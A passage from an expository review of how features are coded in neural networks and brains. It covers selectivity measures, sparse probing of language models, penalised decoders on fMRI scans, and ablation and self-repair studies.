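The list-trained network also needed five times as much training with the large vocabulary as with the small one, so difficulty might have been the cause. To check, the researchers made the single-word task harder by shrinking the hidden layer to as few as ten units. Training then took up to 10 million trials, but no unit scored above 0.5.

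However, letter units that are simply on or off can't fully specify the words. If the units for b, c, a, e, p and n are all on, the words could be "bap" and "cen" or "cap" and "ben". The network must also store which letters belong together and in what order. The 14 selective units make up only 7% of the layer, and although they represent letters locally, each word still involves several of them. The result is good evidence that training can produce some local units, but it fits a mixed code better than a purely local one.

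The selective units hardly changed the sparsity of the layer. A typical word drove 20% of the units above half strength in the list-trained network without selective units, and 14% in the one with them. A layer can gain local units while its activity stays fairly dense, so a measure of activation sparsity may not detect the change.

Another candidate cause is an arbitrary task, in which similar inputs need unrelated outputs. Overlapping patterns hinder such a task, so a network might do better to keep its inputs apart. Vankov and Bowers (2017), in *Do arbitrary input-output mappings in parallel distributed processing networks require localist coding?*, paired random patterns on 500 input units with random patterns on 50 output units. They varied the density of the inputs, the size of the hidden layer and the number of pairs, and trained ten networks on each of the 36 combinations. No unit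 scored above 0.3 in any network. Sorting the inputs into 50 categories, each with one output pattern, made no difference.

Photographs of faces gave a different result. With ten pictures of each person and a separate output for every picture, the network again learned no local units. When all the pictures of a person shared one output, it learned an average of six person-specific codes in a hidden layer of 500 units. Vankov and Bowers say they have no good explanation for the difference. A unit that responded to one person more than to all but one of the other photographs would still fail their test, so a network without local units may contain many highly selective ones.

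*When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (Gale, Martin and Bowers, 2018) examined more systematically the conditions under which local units appear. The networks sorted 500-bit inputs into ten classes. Every member of a class had the same block of 50 bits switched on, and the other bits were random. Local units usually made up between 0 and 10% of the hidden layer. Their share peaked in layers of 500 hidden units, and their number peaked in layers of 1,000. The researchers suggest that very large layers have so much spare capacity that they don't need local codes.

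Sparser inputs produced more local units, and the largest jump came when only one in nine of the random bits was on. This is unsurprising given the design of the inputs. A hidden unit that adds up the 50 bits of one class's block gets a total of 50 for its own class. For any other class, it gets an average of 5.6 if one random bit in nine is on, compared with 16.7 if one in three is on. The sparser inputs therefore make the class easier to detect with a single unit. When the researchers randomly switched off about 40% of the bits in each block, local units disappeared.

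Networks with one output unit per class had hardly any local hidden units, and those with distributed output patterns had more, which was the opposite of what Gale and colleagues expected. They infer that a network needs only a few local codes and doesn't learn more if the output layer already provides them. That can't be a general rule, because the word-list networks had one output unit per letter and still developed letter units in the hidden layer.

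The survey also tested dropout, a training method that randomly silences a fraction of the units at each step. The average number of local units was 18 without dropout, 16 with 20% dropout, 21 with 50%, 35 with 70% and 74 with 90%. Individual networks varied widely, from none to 125 at the highest rate. With ten classes, 74 local units is about seven per class, so the information about a class is spread over several units that aren't shared with other classes. In van Gelder's terms, the code is extended but not superposed. The increase therefore need not contradict the theoretical expectation that silencing units favours spreading. Dropout appears to have encouraged redundant units, each of which can still be selective.

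These counts aren't directly comparable with those of Vankov and Bowers, because the survey included any unit with a score above 0.05. Its inputs also had a built-in shortcut for each class, which natural data may not have.

### "Detectors" in image classifiers

Researchers have reported many more selective units in deep networks for photographs, but they have also used more lenient measures. One example is Network Dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes the method as using 60,000 images in which people have labelled the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts. It measures the overlap between the area that activates a unit and the area that shows a concept, as a fraction of the total area covered by either. A unit counts as a detector if this fraction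 exceeds 0.04, so two areas of equal size need to share only about 8% of their pixels.

Another popular measure is based on what the 60 images that activate a unit most strongly have in common. Zhou and colleagues (2015) counted a unit as a detector if more than 75% of these images showed the same thing. One unit qualified as a lamp detector because 84% of its images showed lamps.

Gale and colleagues compared such measures on AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier with 1,000 categories. They recorded more than 5,000 units in its last three hidden layers, using the 721,536 photographs that the network classified correctly, about 720 per category. A hypothetical unit illustrates how much the measures can differ on data of this size. It responds at about full strength to 72 of 720 lamps and to 1% of all other images, and to nothing else. Lamps make up 50 of its 60 strongest responses.

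| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Top-60 precision | share of the 60 strongest images that show lamps | 0.83 |
| Class-mean selectivity | average activity for lamps and for everything else | 0.82 |
| Hit rate | share of all lamps that activate the unit | 0.10 |
| Maximum informedness | hit rate minus false-alarm rate, at the best threshold | 0.10 at most |

The unit does not activate for 90% of the lamp images, and about 99% of the images that do activate it show something else, even though it is an excellent lamp detector by the first two measures.

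Examples of a unit's strongest responses overstate its selectivity because they don't show how it behaves at its usual levels of activity. Sixty images are less than 0.01% of this set, and thousands of others activate the unit only a little less. A similar problem arises in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, where many shared units had one large weight and several small ones. Images synthesised to excite a unit as much as possible can overstate selectivity for the same reason.

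In AlexNet, Gale and colleagues found that precision and class-mean selectivity gave misleadingly high estimates of how selective units were. The most selective units had low hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both, and none was nearly as selective as the letter units in recurrent networks. Units that Network Dissection had labelled as object detectors in two later classifiers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, had the same faults.

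These results are strong evidence against object detectors, but weaker evidence against meaningful units. A unit that detects lamps poorly might detect bright round shapes well, since those shapes appear in only some photographs of lamps and in many photographs of other things. Recordings from living brains make this more plausible. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports that verbal descriptions of visual features can describe the selectivity of most of the monkey neurons it examined. It concludes that interpretable single neurons are more common than classically thought, but does not claim to settle the debate. Describing what excites a neuron also does not show how many other neurons respond to the same feature.

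### Shared units and activation ranges in language models

Several studies have looked at whether units in language models are polysemantic, meaning that the same unit responds to different concepts. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ranked the units of GPT-2, an early language model, by average absolute activity for each class in a dataset and took the top 30% for each. For film reviews labelled positive or negative, the two sets overlapped by more than 60%, which the researchers interpreted as a high degree of polysemanticity.

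That conclusion is stronger than the number justifies. Two random selections of 30% of the units would share about 30% of their members. A unit that is always very active will also rank highly for both classes, whatever it represents. And "positive" and "negative" may be two values of a single feature, so a unit that is high for one and low for the other could have just one meaning. The recorded units were also components of a layer's output rather than hidden neurons, and there is less reason to expect features to line up with individual output components.

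The more interesting finding concerns how active the shared units were. For each class, a unit's activity roughly followed a bell curve, and in the highest-ranked units the curves for different classes often had different centres. Haider and colleagues therefore assign a concept to a range of a unit's activity instead of the whole unit. The range is

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ],

where μ is the unit's mean activity for the concept and σ its standard deviation. This covers about 99% of a bell curve. In GPT-2, the curves overlapped heavily in the early layers and began to separate around the fifth or sixth of its 12 layers.

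A range this wide isolates a concept only if the curves are far apart. If another class has the same standard deviation and its mean is one standard deviation away, 93% of its activity also falls inside the range. If its mean is three standard deviations away, 31% does. In BERT, an older language model, 86% of the comparisons between two classes on a dataset with 14 topics showed less than 25% overlap. In the newer Llama-3.2-3B, only 4% of the comparisons on an emotion dataset showed less than 25% overlap, and 42% showed more than 75%.

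The researchers tested the ranges by setting a unit to zero only when its activity fell inside the target concept's range. On news articles, this lowered GPT-2's accuracy on the target class by 85 percentage points and on the other classes by 6. Setting the same units to zero regardless of their activity lowered accuracy by 87 and 16 points, respectively. In Llama, however, the range method lowered accuracy on the other classes by 48 points, compared with 66 when the units were always set to zero. Activation ranges thus capture some information that a yes-or-no label for each unit omits, but the units are still shared between concepts.

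A search for units tied to particular people and places produced more local-looking results. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, examined the hidden neurons of seven language models. For each of 200 well-known entities, such as Barack Obama, they used prompts about different aspects of the same entity and scored every neuron by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z),

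where z is the neuron's activity relative to its usual level on 399 generic prompts. A neuron with a mean z of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, and halving the standard deviation doubles the score. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in one of the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities. Most misspellings and rephrasings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, and the researchers saw similar stability for acronyms and translations of other names.

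A neuron scores highly if it responds strongly and consistently to one entity, but the score doesn't compare this with its responses to other entities. A neuron that responded equally to every American president could still rank first for Obama, so the ranking alone can't show that a neuron is exclusive to one entity. Interventions give better evidence. Suppressing the chosen neuron selectively impaired recall for 131 of the 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B, though the results were weaker in other model families.

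### Two indices on the same layer

Most of these studies measure either how selective units are or how widely a feature is spread. *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks* (Peck, Lu and Rissman, 2026) reports an index of each for the same hidden layer of 150 recurrent units. The network received a stream of objects and had to predict the next one. Most objects came in pairs that depended on a hidden context: X was followed by Y in context A and by Z in context B. The context switched every 50 pairs, without a signal.

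The sparse index is the share of units whose average activity does not differ significantly between contexts, so a high value means few units are sensitive to context. The distributed index compares the layer's activity patterns for the same object. It rises as patterns from different contexts move further apart relative to patterns from the same context.

The researchers trained 50 networks at each of eight scales of initial weights. Networks with small initial weights had high sparse indices and mostly predicted the pairs from the context they had seen last. The distributed index peaked when the initial weights lay between −0.6 and 0.6. Only these networks beat chance in both contexts when they had to choose between the two contexts' answers. Across the 300 networks with moderate or large initial weights, those with a higher distributed index tended to make these choices more accurately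 in both contexts. The sparse index was significantly related to accuracy only in context B.

The sparse and distributed indices don't measure opposite ends of one scale, so the results don't establish that a distributed code for context works better than a local one. A network that ignores context completely would have a sparse index of 1 without a single "context cell". A unit that responds to X in context A and equally strongly to another object in context B may have the same average in both, so it would count as insensitive to context even though it helps to separate the contexts. The distributed index measures how far apart two patterns are, regardless of how many units separate them. With Euclidean distance, one unit that changes by 1 contributes as much as 100 units that each change by 0.1. The study shows that keeping contexts apart is associated with success on this task, but it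 doesn't show how many units are involved.

### Selective units that the network may not need

Even perfect selectivity wouldn't show that a network uses a unit, since the unit may be redundant or have little influence on later layers. In one of the word-list networks, Bowers and colleagues found that removing a unit with a selectivity of 0.99 for the letter "i" caused no errors on words containing that letter, while removing another with a selectivity of 0.42 made the network fail on all of them.

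## Decoding studies of how many units carry a feature, and what a sparse decoder misses

Scoring recordings one unit at a time can miss a feature that shows up only in a combination of units. In decoding studies, researchers instead choose a feature and train a probe to predict it from a whole layer's activity. They then limit how many units the probe may use and measure how much its accuracy drops.

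### Accuracy as a function of k

A *k-sparse probe* is a linear classifier with at most k non-zero weights. It multiplies the activity of each of its k units by a weight, adds the results and classifies the feature as present if the total passes a threshold. To measure how widely a feature is spread, the researcher trains probes with different values of k and tests each on new inputs. If accuracy is near its ceiling at k = 1, a single unit is enough to read the feature. If accuracy keeps rising up to k = 200, the information seems to be spread over many units.

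Researchers often score such probes with

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds.

The first section gave codes for kittens, adult cats, puppies and adult dogs. If all four animals are equally common, a probe for "kitten" reaches an F1 of 1 with one unit of the local code. In the dense code, the best single unit is positive for kittens and one other animal, so its precision is 0.5, its recall 1 and its F1 0.67. Units 2 and 3 together give a perfect score, because they add up to 1 for a kitten and to 0 or −1 for the other animals. Units 2 and 4 work equally well, as do units 3 and 4. The curve therefore reaches its ceiling at k = 2, although three units carry information about kittens. It can miss even more units when they are redundant. Ten exact copies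 of a kitten unit give the same curve as one, with an F1 of 1 at k = 1.

Finding the best k units is difficult because there are so many possible sets, about 1.4 billion sets of three in a layer of 2,048 neurons. The quickest methods score each unit separately, for example by how much its average activity changes when the feature is present, and keep the top k. This can select two units that carry the same information and miss one that helps only in combination with others. A slower method trains a probe on many units, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains and repeats. For small k, an optimisation algorithm can find a set and prove that no other set fits the training data better.

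### Sparse probes in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied the last two methods to the hidden neurons of seven Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They probed for more than 100 features, such as the programming language of a file, the part of speech of a word and the occupation of a named person. The models are small by present standards, and all seven come from one family trained on the same data.

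In the early layers, the researchers looked for neurons that respond to compound terms such as "social security" but not to phrases containing just one of the two words. Many single neurons passed this test almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text they also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed. The toy models predict this kind of sharing for rare features that never occur together, as is the case here because a given word can complete only one two-word phrase at a time. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also tended to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which help suppress interference.

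In the middle layers, the probes found single neurons that were active almost only in a particular context, such as French text, Go code or patent documents. Gurnee and colleagues think these neurons are probably monosemantic but stress that this is hard to prove. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages, and any random sample of text could miss a second feature if it were rare enough.

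Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the trend varied by feature. As models grew, programming languages and facts about people could be decoded from fewer neurons, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest properties of the text, the smallest models had the sparsest codes. One possible reason is that a large model has enough neurons to split a feature into narrower ones. It might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting instead of one neuron for all words in capitals. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons, even though each narrower feature had its own.

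How a probe's accuracy changes with the number of neurons it uses depends on how the researcher defines the feature. Suppose a model has one neuron for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays soccer". A probe for living female soccer players does badly with one neuron and well with three. A feature in superposition over three polysemantic neurons would give the same result.

A high k is also ambiguous. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for false statements, accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 neurons, where it reached 90% in the best layer. The models might represent falsehood in a highly distributed way, but the researchers suspect that the probe picked up a general pattern of confusion after unexpected words. A probe with a thousand weights can combine many loosely related cues into a feature, even if the network never does.

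A high score at k = 1 can be misleading too. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen comparison words to lower the score. For compound words, one to five neurons in a layer usually stood out, but each of the 50 best neurons had a high F1 by itself. A feature readable from one neuron may therefore be readable from dozens. The task was fairly easy, so this doesn't show that the network relies on all 50.

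More recent work on larger models supports this caution. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ran sparse probes on neurons and on transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained to reproduce what a layer computes. The neurons matched or beat all eight transcoders, which covered models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, even though a dictionary with separate entries for more concepts should be easier to probe. For common two-word phrases, the study then checked what most strongly activated the entry or neuron the probe had selected. It was the target phrase in 76% of cases for transcoders and almost never for neurons. A sparse probe can thus be accurate without any of its chosen units standing for the concept, so its success at low k is weak evidence for a local code.

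### How the penalty shapes the answer

Many decoders have no fixed k. They use every unit but penalise the weights, and the choice of penalty can determine whether the feature looks local or distributed.

Suppose ten units carry identical copies of a feature, and the decoder works best when its ten weights add up to 1. The sum of squared weights is 1 if one unit gets all the weight, and 0.1 if each unit gets a tenth, so an L2 penalty divides the weight equally. The sum of absolute weights is 1 however the weight is divided, provided no weight is negative. An L1 penalty therefore doesn't favour any of these divisions, and the result depends on details of the fitting algorithm.

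Real copies of a feature differ in how noisy they are. Suppose ten units each carry a feature with variance 1 plus independent noise, and the noise has variance 0.5 in two clean units and 3 in the other eight. Researchers commonly rescale all units to the same total variance before fitting, which leaves a weaker signal of the feature in the noisy units. If a decoder fitted to the rescaled units minimises half the mean squared error plus 0.25 times the L1 norm of its weights, it gives exactly zero weight to all but the two clean units. An L2 penalty gives all ten some weight.

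The eight discarded units are far from useless:

| Units averaged | Share of the feature's variance explained |
|---|---|
| 2 clean units | 80% |
| 8 noisy units | 73% |
| all 10, weighted by how clean they are | 87% |

Someone who used the L1 decoder to locate the feature would conclude that two units carry it. Without the rescaling, the same penalty would keep all ten units, because each carries the feature at the same strength.

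Decoders can also give weight to units that don't carry the feature at all. If unit 1 contains the feature plus some noise, and unit 2 contains only the same noise, a good decoder needs both units, because subtracting unit 2 from unit 1 recovers the feature exactly.

### Searchlights and their blind spot

Brain-imaging researchers face the same problem, because functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of voxels, while a typical experiment shows only a few dozen images of each kind. A decoder with a free weight for every voxel would fit the noise. A popular solution is *searchlight analysis*, which trains a separate classifier on each small neighbourhood of voxels. Plotting each classifier's accuracy at the centre of its neighbourhood gives a map of where the feature can be decoded.

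A searchlight can't combine information from distant places. Suppose sixteen distant regions each respond more to faces than to other images, by half a standard deviation, with independent noise. If half the images are faces, a decoder for one region is right about 60% of the time, while a decoder for all sixteen is right about 84% of the time. With few images, the decoders for single regions might all fail to do detectably better than chance. Researchers also usually average the maps of several people, which can hide a signal that lies in a different place in each person.

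Kumar, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *Searching through functional space reveals distributed visual, auditory, and semantic coding*, built searchlights from voxels that respond similarly, wherever they are in the brain. They used half of a television episode to place every voxel in a 200-dimensional space where voxels with similar responses are close together, and each searchlight took the 342 nearest voxels in this space. On the other half of the episode, the best 1% of these searchlights decoded the meaning of scenes 94% better, relative to chance, than the best 1% of ordinary searchlights, which group voxels that are physically close. In a separate experiment with six categories of image, the gain was about 13%. They also simulated scans, and the new method had its largest advantage when they scattered the signal most widely.

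Grouping voxels with similar responses averages out their noise, so these gains are good evidence that distant voxels hold related information. They don't show that the brain itself combines those voxels.

### A simulation with known carriers

In a brain scan, nobody knows which voxels carry a feature, so it is hard to tell which decoding method maps it correctly. Cox and Rogers (2021), in *Finding Distributed Needles in Neural Haystacks*, avoided this problem by simulating scans from a small neural network. The network learned to reproduce 72 input patterns, half from category A and half from category B. They trained it ten times from different initial weights, treated each trained network as one participant, and added noise to the units' activity to imitate voxels.

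Some input and output units were slightly but consistently more active for one category. The informative hidden units used a distributed code, in which members of the same category always produced similar patterns across the units, but a single unit might favour A in one network, B in another and neither in a third. Other units responded to the patterns without encoding the category, and 28 irrelevant units contained only noise. Cox and Rogers arranged the hidden units in two ways. The informative units were grouped together in one arrangement and split across four separate regions in the other, where they were mixed with uninformative units and their exact positions differed between networks.

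| Method | Accuracy on new items | Informative units found |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing each unit's averages | not a decoder | input and output units, but not the hidden code |
| Searchlight of the best size | separate score for each location | half of the input and output code; almost all of the hidden code when grouped, none when dispersed |
| L2 decoder | 59.2% | weight on every unit, informative or not |
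| L1 decoder | 57.2% | three units |
| Structured penalty | 68.3% | much of the input and output code and almost all of the hidden code, in both layouts |

The L1 and L2 decoders were about equally accurate, and both were better than the 50% expected by chance. But from the L1 weights one would conclude that the category was in three units, and from the L2 weights that it was spread across all of them. The three units the L1 decoder selected were informative, but it missed most of the other informative units. Keeping only the largest quarter of the L2 weights didn't help identify them, because informative units were no more likely than chance to have large weights.

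The structured penalty was Cox and Rogers's own method, the *sparse-overlapping-sets LASSO*. (LASSO is the usual name for regression with an L1 penalty.) It divides the voxels into overlapping neighbourhoods, each containing the voxels near one location from all participants. Every participant has separate weights, but the method fits them all at once by minimising

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × h,

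h = Σₛ [ (1 − γ) Σᵢ |βₛ,ᵢ| + γ √(Σᵢ βₛ,ᵢ²) ],

where βₛ,ᵢ is the weight of voxel i in set s. The number λ sets the strength of the whole penalty, and γ sets how much grouping matters. With γ = 0, only the L1 part remains.

The grouping term is a group penalty, like those some researchers apply to a network's own weights during training. With γ = 0.5 and no overlap between sets, the penalty for two weights of 1 is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.41, or about 1.71, if they are in the same set, and 2 if they are in different sets. The method therefore favours locations where several voxels are useful, in one participant or across many. It doesn't require these voxels to have the same weights, so one can be more active for faces and its neighbour less active. Cox and Rogers chose λ and γ by testing many values on held-out data, so the chosen values could give little or no grouping.

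The methods differed in their training data as well as their penalties. The structured method learned from ten networks together, while the L1 and L2 decoders were each trained on one network at a time. Even in the dispersed layout, the informative units stayed within the same four regions in every network, which suits a method designed to find shared locations. The simulation is strong evidence that ordinary sparse decoders can miss most of the informative units, but weaker evidence that the structured method would do as well if those units had no common locations.

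### Faces and places

Cox and Rogers then analysed fMRI scans of ten people who had viewed 90 images of celebrities, famous places and objects. When decoding whether an image showed a face, the L1 decoder was 88.6% accurate on new images and the structured method 86.8%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But they produced very different maps, and accuracy alone couldn't show which was more complete. The L1 decoder consistently selected voxels towards the back and underside of the brain, around areas that researchers have long associated with faces. The structured method selected these too, along with voxels in all four lobes.

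The extra voxels might have carried no information about faces and only helped to cancel noise, as unit 2 did in the subtraction example. To test this, Cox and Rogers removed the known face and place regions and trained the structured decoder on the rest of the cortex. It was 87% accurate, compared with 83% for a decoder trained only on the known regions. They then restricted both decoders to the frontal and parietal lobes. The structured decoder reached 85.5%, and the L1 decoder reached 82.2% using voxels that its whole-brain version had left out. The whole-brain version had left them out because other voxels were enough, just as the L1 decoder left out the eight noisy units.

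When Cox and Rogers decoded places instead of faces, the structured method was 79.3% accurate and chose voxels mostly in the regions already known to respond to places, so it doesn't produce a widespread map for every category. However, they reported the removal tests only for faces. Since a decoder that favours sparsity can leave out informative voxels, it is unclear whether the remaining voxels could also distinguish places.

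The results also don't show that frontal and parietal regions help people perceive faces, because activity outside the visual regions might reflect recognising a famous person or forming an opinion of them. Participants were rating how much they liked the celebrities and places, and how familiar they found the objects. Cox and Rogers reply that standard methods gave the usual results on the same scans, so the task can't explain the difference between maps. This suggests that the choice of method matters, but the structured decoder may be better at detecting the task's effects.

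### Searching again after the first answer

A simple way to find more carriers is to fit a sparse decoder, set aside the units it selected, fit another to the rest, and repeat until accuracy falls to chance. In the example with ten noisy copies, the first round would find the two clean units and the second would find the other eight. Gurnee and colleagues recommend this kind of iterative pruning for language models, because a probe designed to find the smallest sufficient set may leave out important neurons that are redundant.

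Li, Colón and colleagues (2025), in *Iterated LASSO reveals highly distributed and variable representations*, applied repeated selection with an ordinary L1 penalty to brain scans of eight participants to decode whether each was viewing a face, a place or an object. They classified 98% of new images correctly. The procedure found signals in about 8% of the voxels across the cortex, many outside the visual regions usually associated with object recognition. The locations and direction of the effects varied widely between participants.

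Li and colleagues analysed each person separately, so pooling people can't explain why the signal looked widespread. Their result also shows that an L1 penalty doesn't have to produce a small map if the researcher keeps looking after finding the first sufficient set. The 8% figure could undercount the voxels that carry the signal, since more scans might reveal weaker ones, or overcount them, since selection can include voxels that only help to cancel noise.

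### Readable information that the network may not use

Being able to decode a feature from a unit doesn't prove that the network uses that unit, and neither does the unit's selectivity. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that indicated a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Silencing any one of these neurons barely changed how well the model answered questions about these facts. Other neurons may have carried the same information, or the silenced neurons may have responded to facts the model had already computed elsewhere.

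Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, describe a similar gap between the information that can be read from a model and the information it uses. They studied how models choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are", and examined entries in sparse dictionaries instead of individual units. In the embedding layer, they found seven or eight entries that affected the verb in Pythia-70m, depending on the type of sentence, and one to three in the larger Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. These counts don't measure how many units carry grammatical number, because a single entry can be a direction involving hundreds of units.

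In Pythia-70m, only some of the features that marked plural nouns influenced the verb. A probe could therefore read "plural" accurately from a feature that had no effect on the model's grammar. In another case, artificially strengthening a feature made plural verbs more likely, but in normal operation the feature tracked a noun other than the one the verb had to agree with.

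## Removing and editing units to test single-region explanations

Researchers test whether a network uses the information a unit carries by changing the unit and measuring the effect on the output. These experiments also test single-region explanations, which assign a function to one place in the network, such as a unit, an attention head or a layer.

### What a single-region explanation predicts

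If an image classifier recognises kittens in unit 7, removing that unit should abolish kitten recognition without affecting the network's other abilities. The network should also still recognise kittens after an experimenter silences every other unit in the layer.

In a distributed code, by contrast, removing one unit can have little effect. Suppose k units each carry 1/k of the signal for "kitten", and the network outputs "kitten" when their sum exceeds a threshold. The margin is the amount by which the sum exceeds that threshold. Removing one unit lowers the sum by 1/k, so it changes the output only when the margin is below 1/k. If margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the network stops recognising 10% of the kittens it previously recognised when there are ten units, and 1% when there are a hundred. If every margin is 0.35, removing any three of ten units changes no outputs, but removing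 a fourth stops the network from recognising any kittens.

The same unit may matter more for another feature. If it also carries half the signal for "striped", and the margins are spread in the same way, removing it makes the network miss half the striped objects, so a researcher could mistake it for a stripe unit.

The table compares four ways of carrying "kitten", again with margins spread evenly between 0 and 1.

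| How the layer carries "kitten" | Kittens lost after removing one unit | Kittens recognised by that unit alone |
|---|---|---|
| One unit carries the whole signal | 100% | 100% |
| Ten units carry a tenth each | 10% | 10% |
| Two units carry full copies, and either is enough | 0% | 100% |
| Two units must both be active | 100% | 0% |

Only the first arrangement fits a single-region explanation. Removing units isn't enough to distinguish it from the last arrangement, and removing either of the two full copies alone makes that copy look irrelevant.

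### Double dissociations without modules

Neuropsychologists reasoned from brain damage long before anyone removed units from language models. Their strongest evidence was the double dissociation, in which one patient loses ability A but keeps B, and another loses B but keeps A. For example, a patient called CAV read 55% of abstract words correctly and did worse on concrete ones, while another patient showed the reverse. If only one patient had lost A, the reason might be that A is harder. Opposite deficits in two patients rule that out, so many theorists inferred that A and B depend on separate modules.

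In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut produced both patterns by damaging a single network that had learned to read words through their meanings. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the network had feed-forward connections from spelling to meaning, and recurrent connections that fed activity back to refine the meaning. Concrete words had more semantic features than abstract ones, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections therefore impaired reading of abstract words more, while damage to the recurrent connections impaired reading of concrete words more. Yet the network had no module for either kind of word, and both kinds used both sets of connections.

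This is a good counterexample to inferring one module per category. Location still matters, though, because the lesions revealed a real division of labour between the two sets of connections. A researcher who inferred an "abstract word module" would have misidentified that division.

Chance can also produce a double dissociation. In Plaut's network, random damage to either pathway sometimes produced either deficit. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with only one route, and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. If the difference between two abilities after random damage follows a bell curve centred on zero, about 23 lesions in 1,000 will lie more than two standard deviations to one side, and another 23 to the other. Publishing only those 46 cases would suggest a double dissociation. Chater concludes that double dissociations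 aren't a generally reliable guide to cognitive structure, and that each case should be weighed alongside other evidence. Researchers who work on artificial networks can at least avoid the selection problem by damaging every unit and reporting all the results.

### Do selective units matter?

Two studies of image classifiers systematically damaged units and seemed to reach opposite conclusions. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from three kinds of network and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less harm. The early layers accounted for nearly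 all of this relationship. In a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, highly selective units mattered no more than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explanations based on a network's most selective units may mislead.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed about overall accuracy but looked at each class separately. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. These two classes account for roughly half of the net loss, which is small because it is averaged over all 365 classes. Across units, selectivity predicted the loss in the worst-hit class well but the overall loss poorly.

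Looking only at the worst-hit class slightly exaggerates how specialised a unit is. Suppose removing a unit changed the result for 5% of images, at random and equally often for better and worse. With 200 test images per class, the worst-hit of 365 classes would lose about 5 points of accuracy. But chance is very unlikely to explain the larger drops in the last convolutional layer. More than half the units there each lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points when removed, and removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

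The two sets of results are compatible, and neither supports a strict single-region explanation. Removing the bed unit impaired bedroom recognition without abolishing it, and affected other classes too. Zhou and colleagues then removed several units one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy on a given class. On average, removing five units reduced accuracy on that class by about 28 points and removing ten reduced it by over 40, while removing the same number at random made almost no difference. Recognition of a class thus depends heavily on a small group of units, making it much more local than if it were spread over the whole layer.

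Other networks contain a similar mixture. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that some units mattered for most classes, some for specific classes and some not at all. An earlier experiment described in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) found that removing a class-selective unit impaired performance on particular classes, but not always on the class the unit responded to most strongly.

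How much damage a network can withstand also depends on what it has learned. Morcos and colleagues removed growing numbers of units in random order and found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Training with dropout protected the memorising networks only until the fraction of units removed reached about the fraction dropped during training. The researchers suggest that such a network stores just enough copies of its information to survive dropout. An experiment that removes fewer units than that will not show that any of them matter, even if the network depends entirely on the copies taken together.

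*Selectivity considered harmful* points out another limitation of removing units from a trained network. The method can show whether that network relies on a unit, but not whether it needed to learn selective units, since another network might do the same task without any.

### Later layers compensate

Removing part of a network also changes the input to every later layer, and the later layers may offset the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this *self-repair* in a language model with 7 billion parameters. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. It computes the logits from the residual stream, so one can calculate how much a layer itself adds to the answer's logit, which is the layer's direct effect. The layer's total effect is the change in that logit when an experimenter replaces the layer's output with its output for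 an unrelated prompt and recomputes the later layers.

In most layers, the total effect of removal was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also deprive later layers of information they need. After the researchers removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. (Attention layers move information between tokens, while MLP layers process each token separately.) Some late MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the favoured answer also lowered it less. Over 1,209 factual prompts, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The model was trained without dropout, so practice at coping with missing units can't explain the result.

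Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair for a single attention head as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Someone who ranked heads by this drop would credit the head with only 40% of its direct contribution. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, but it varied so much from token to token that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

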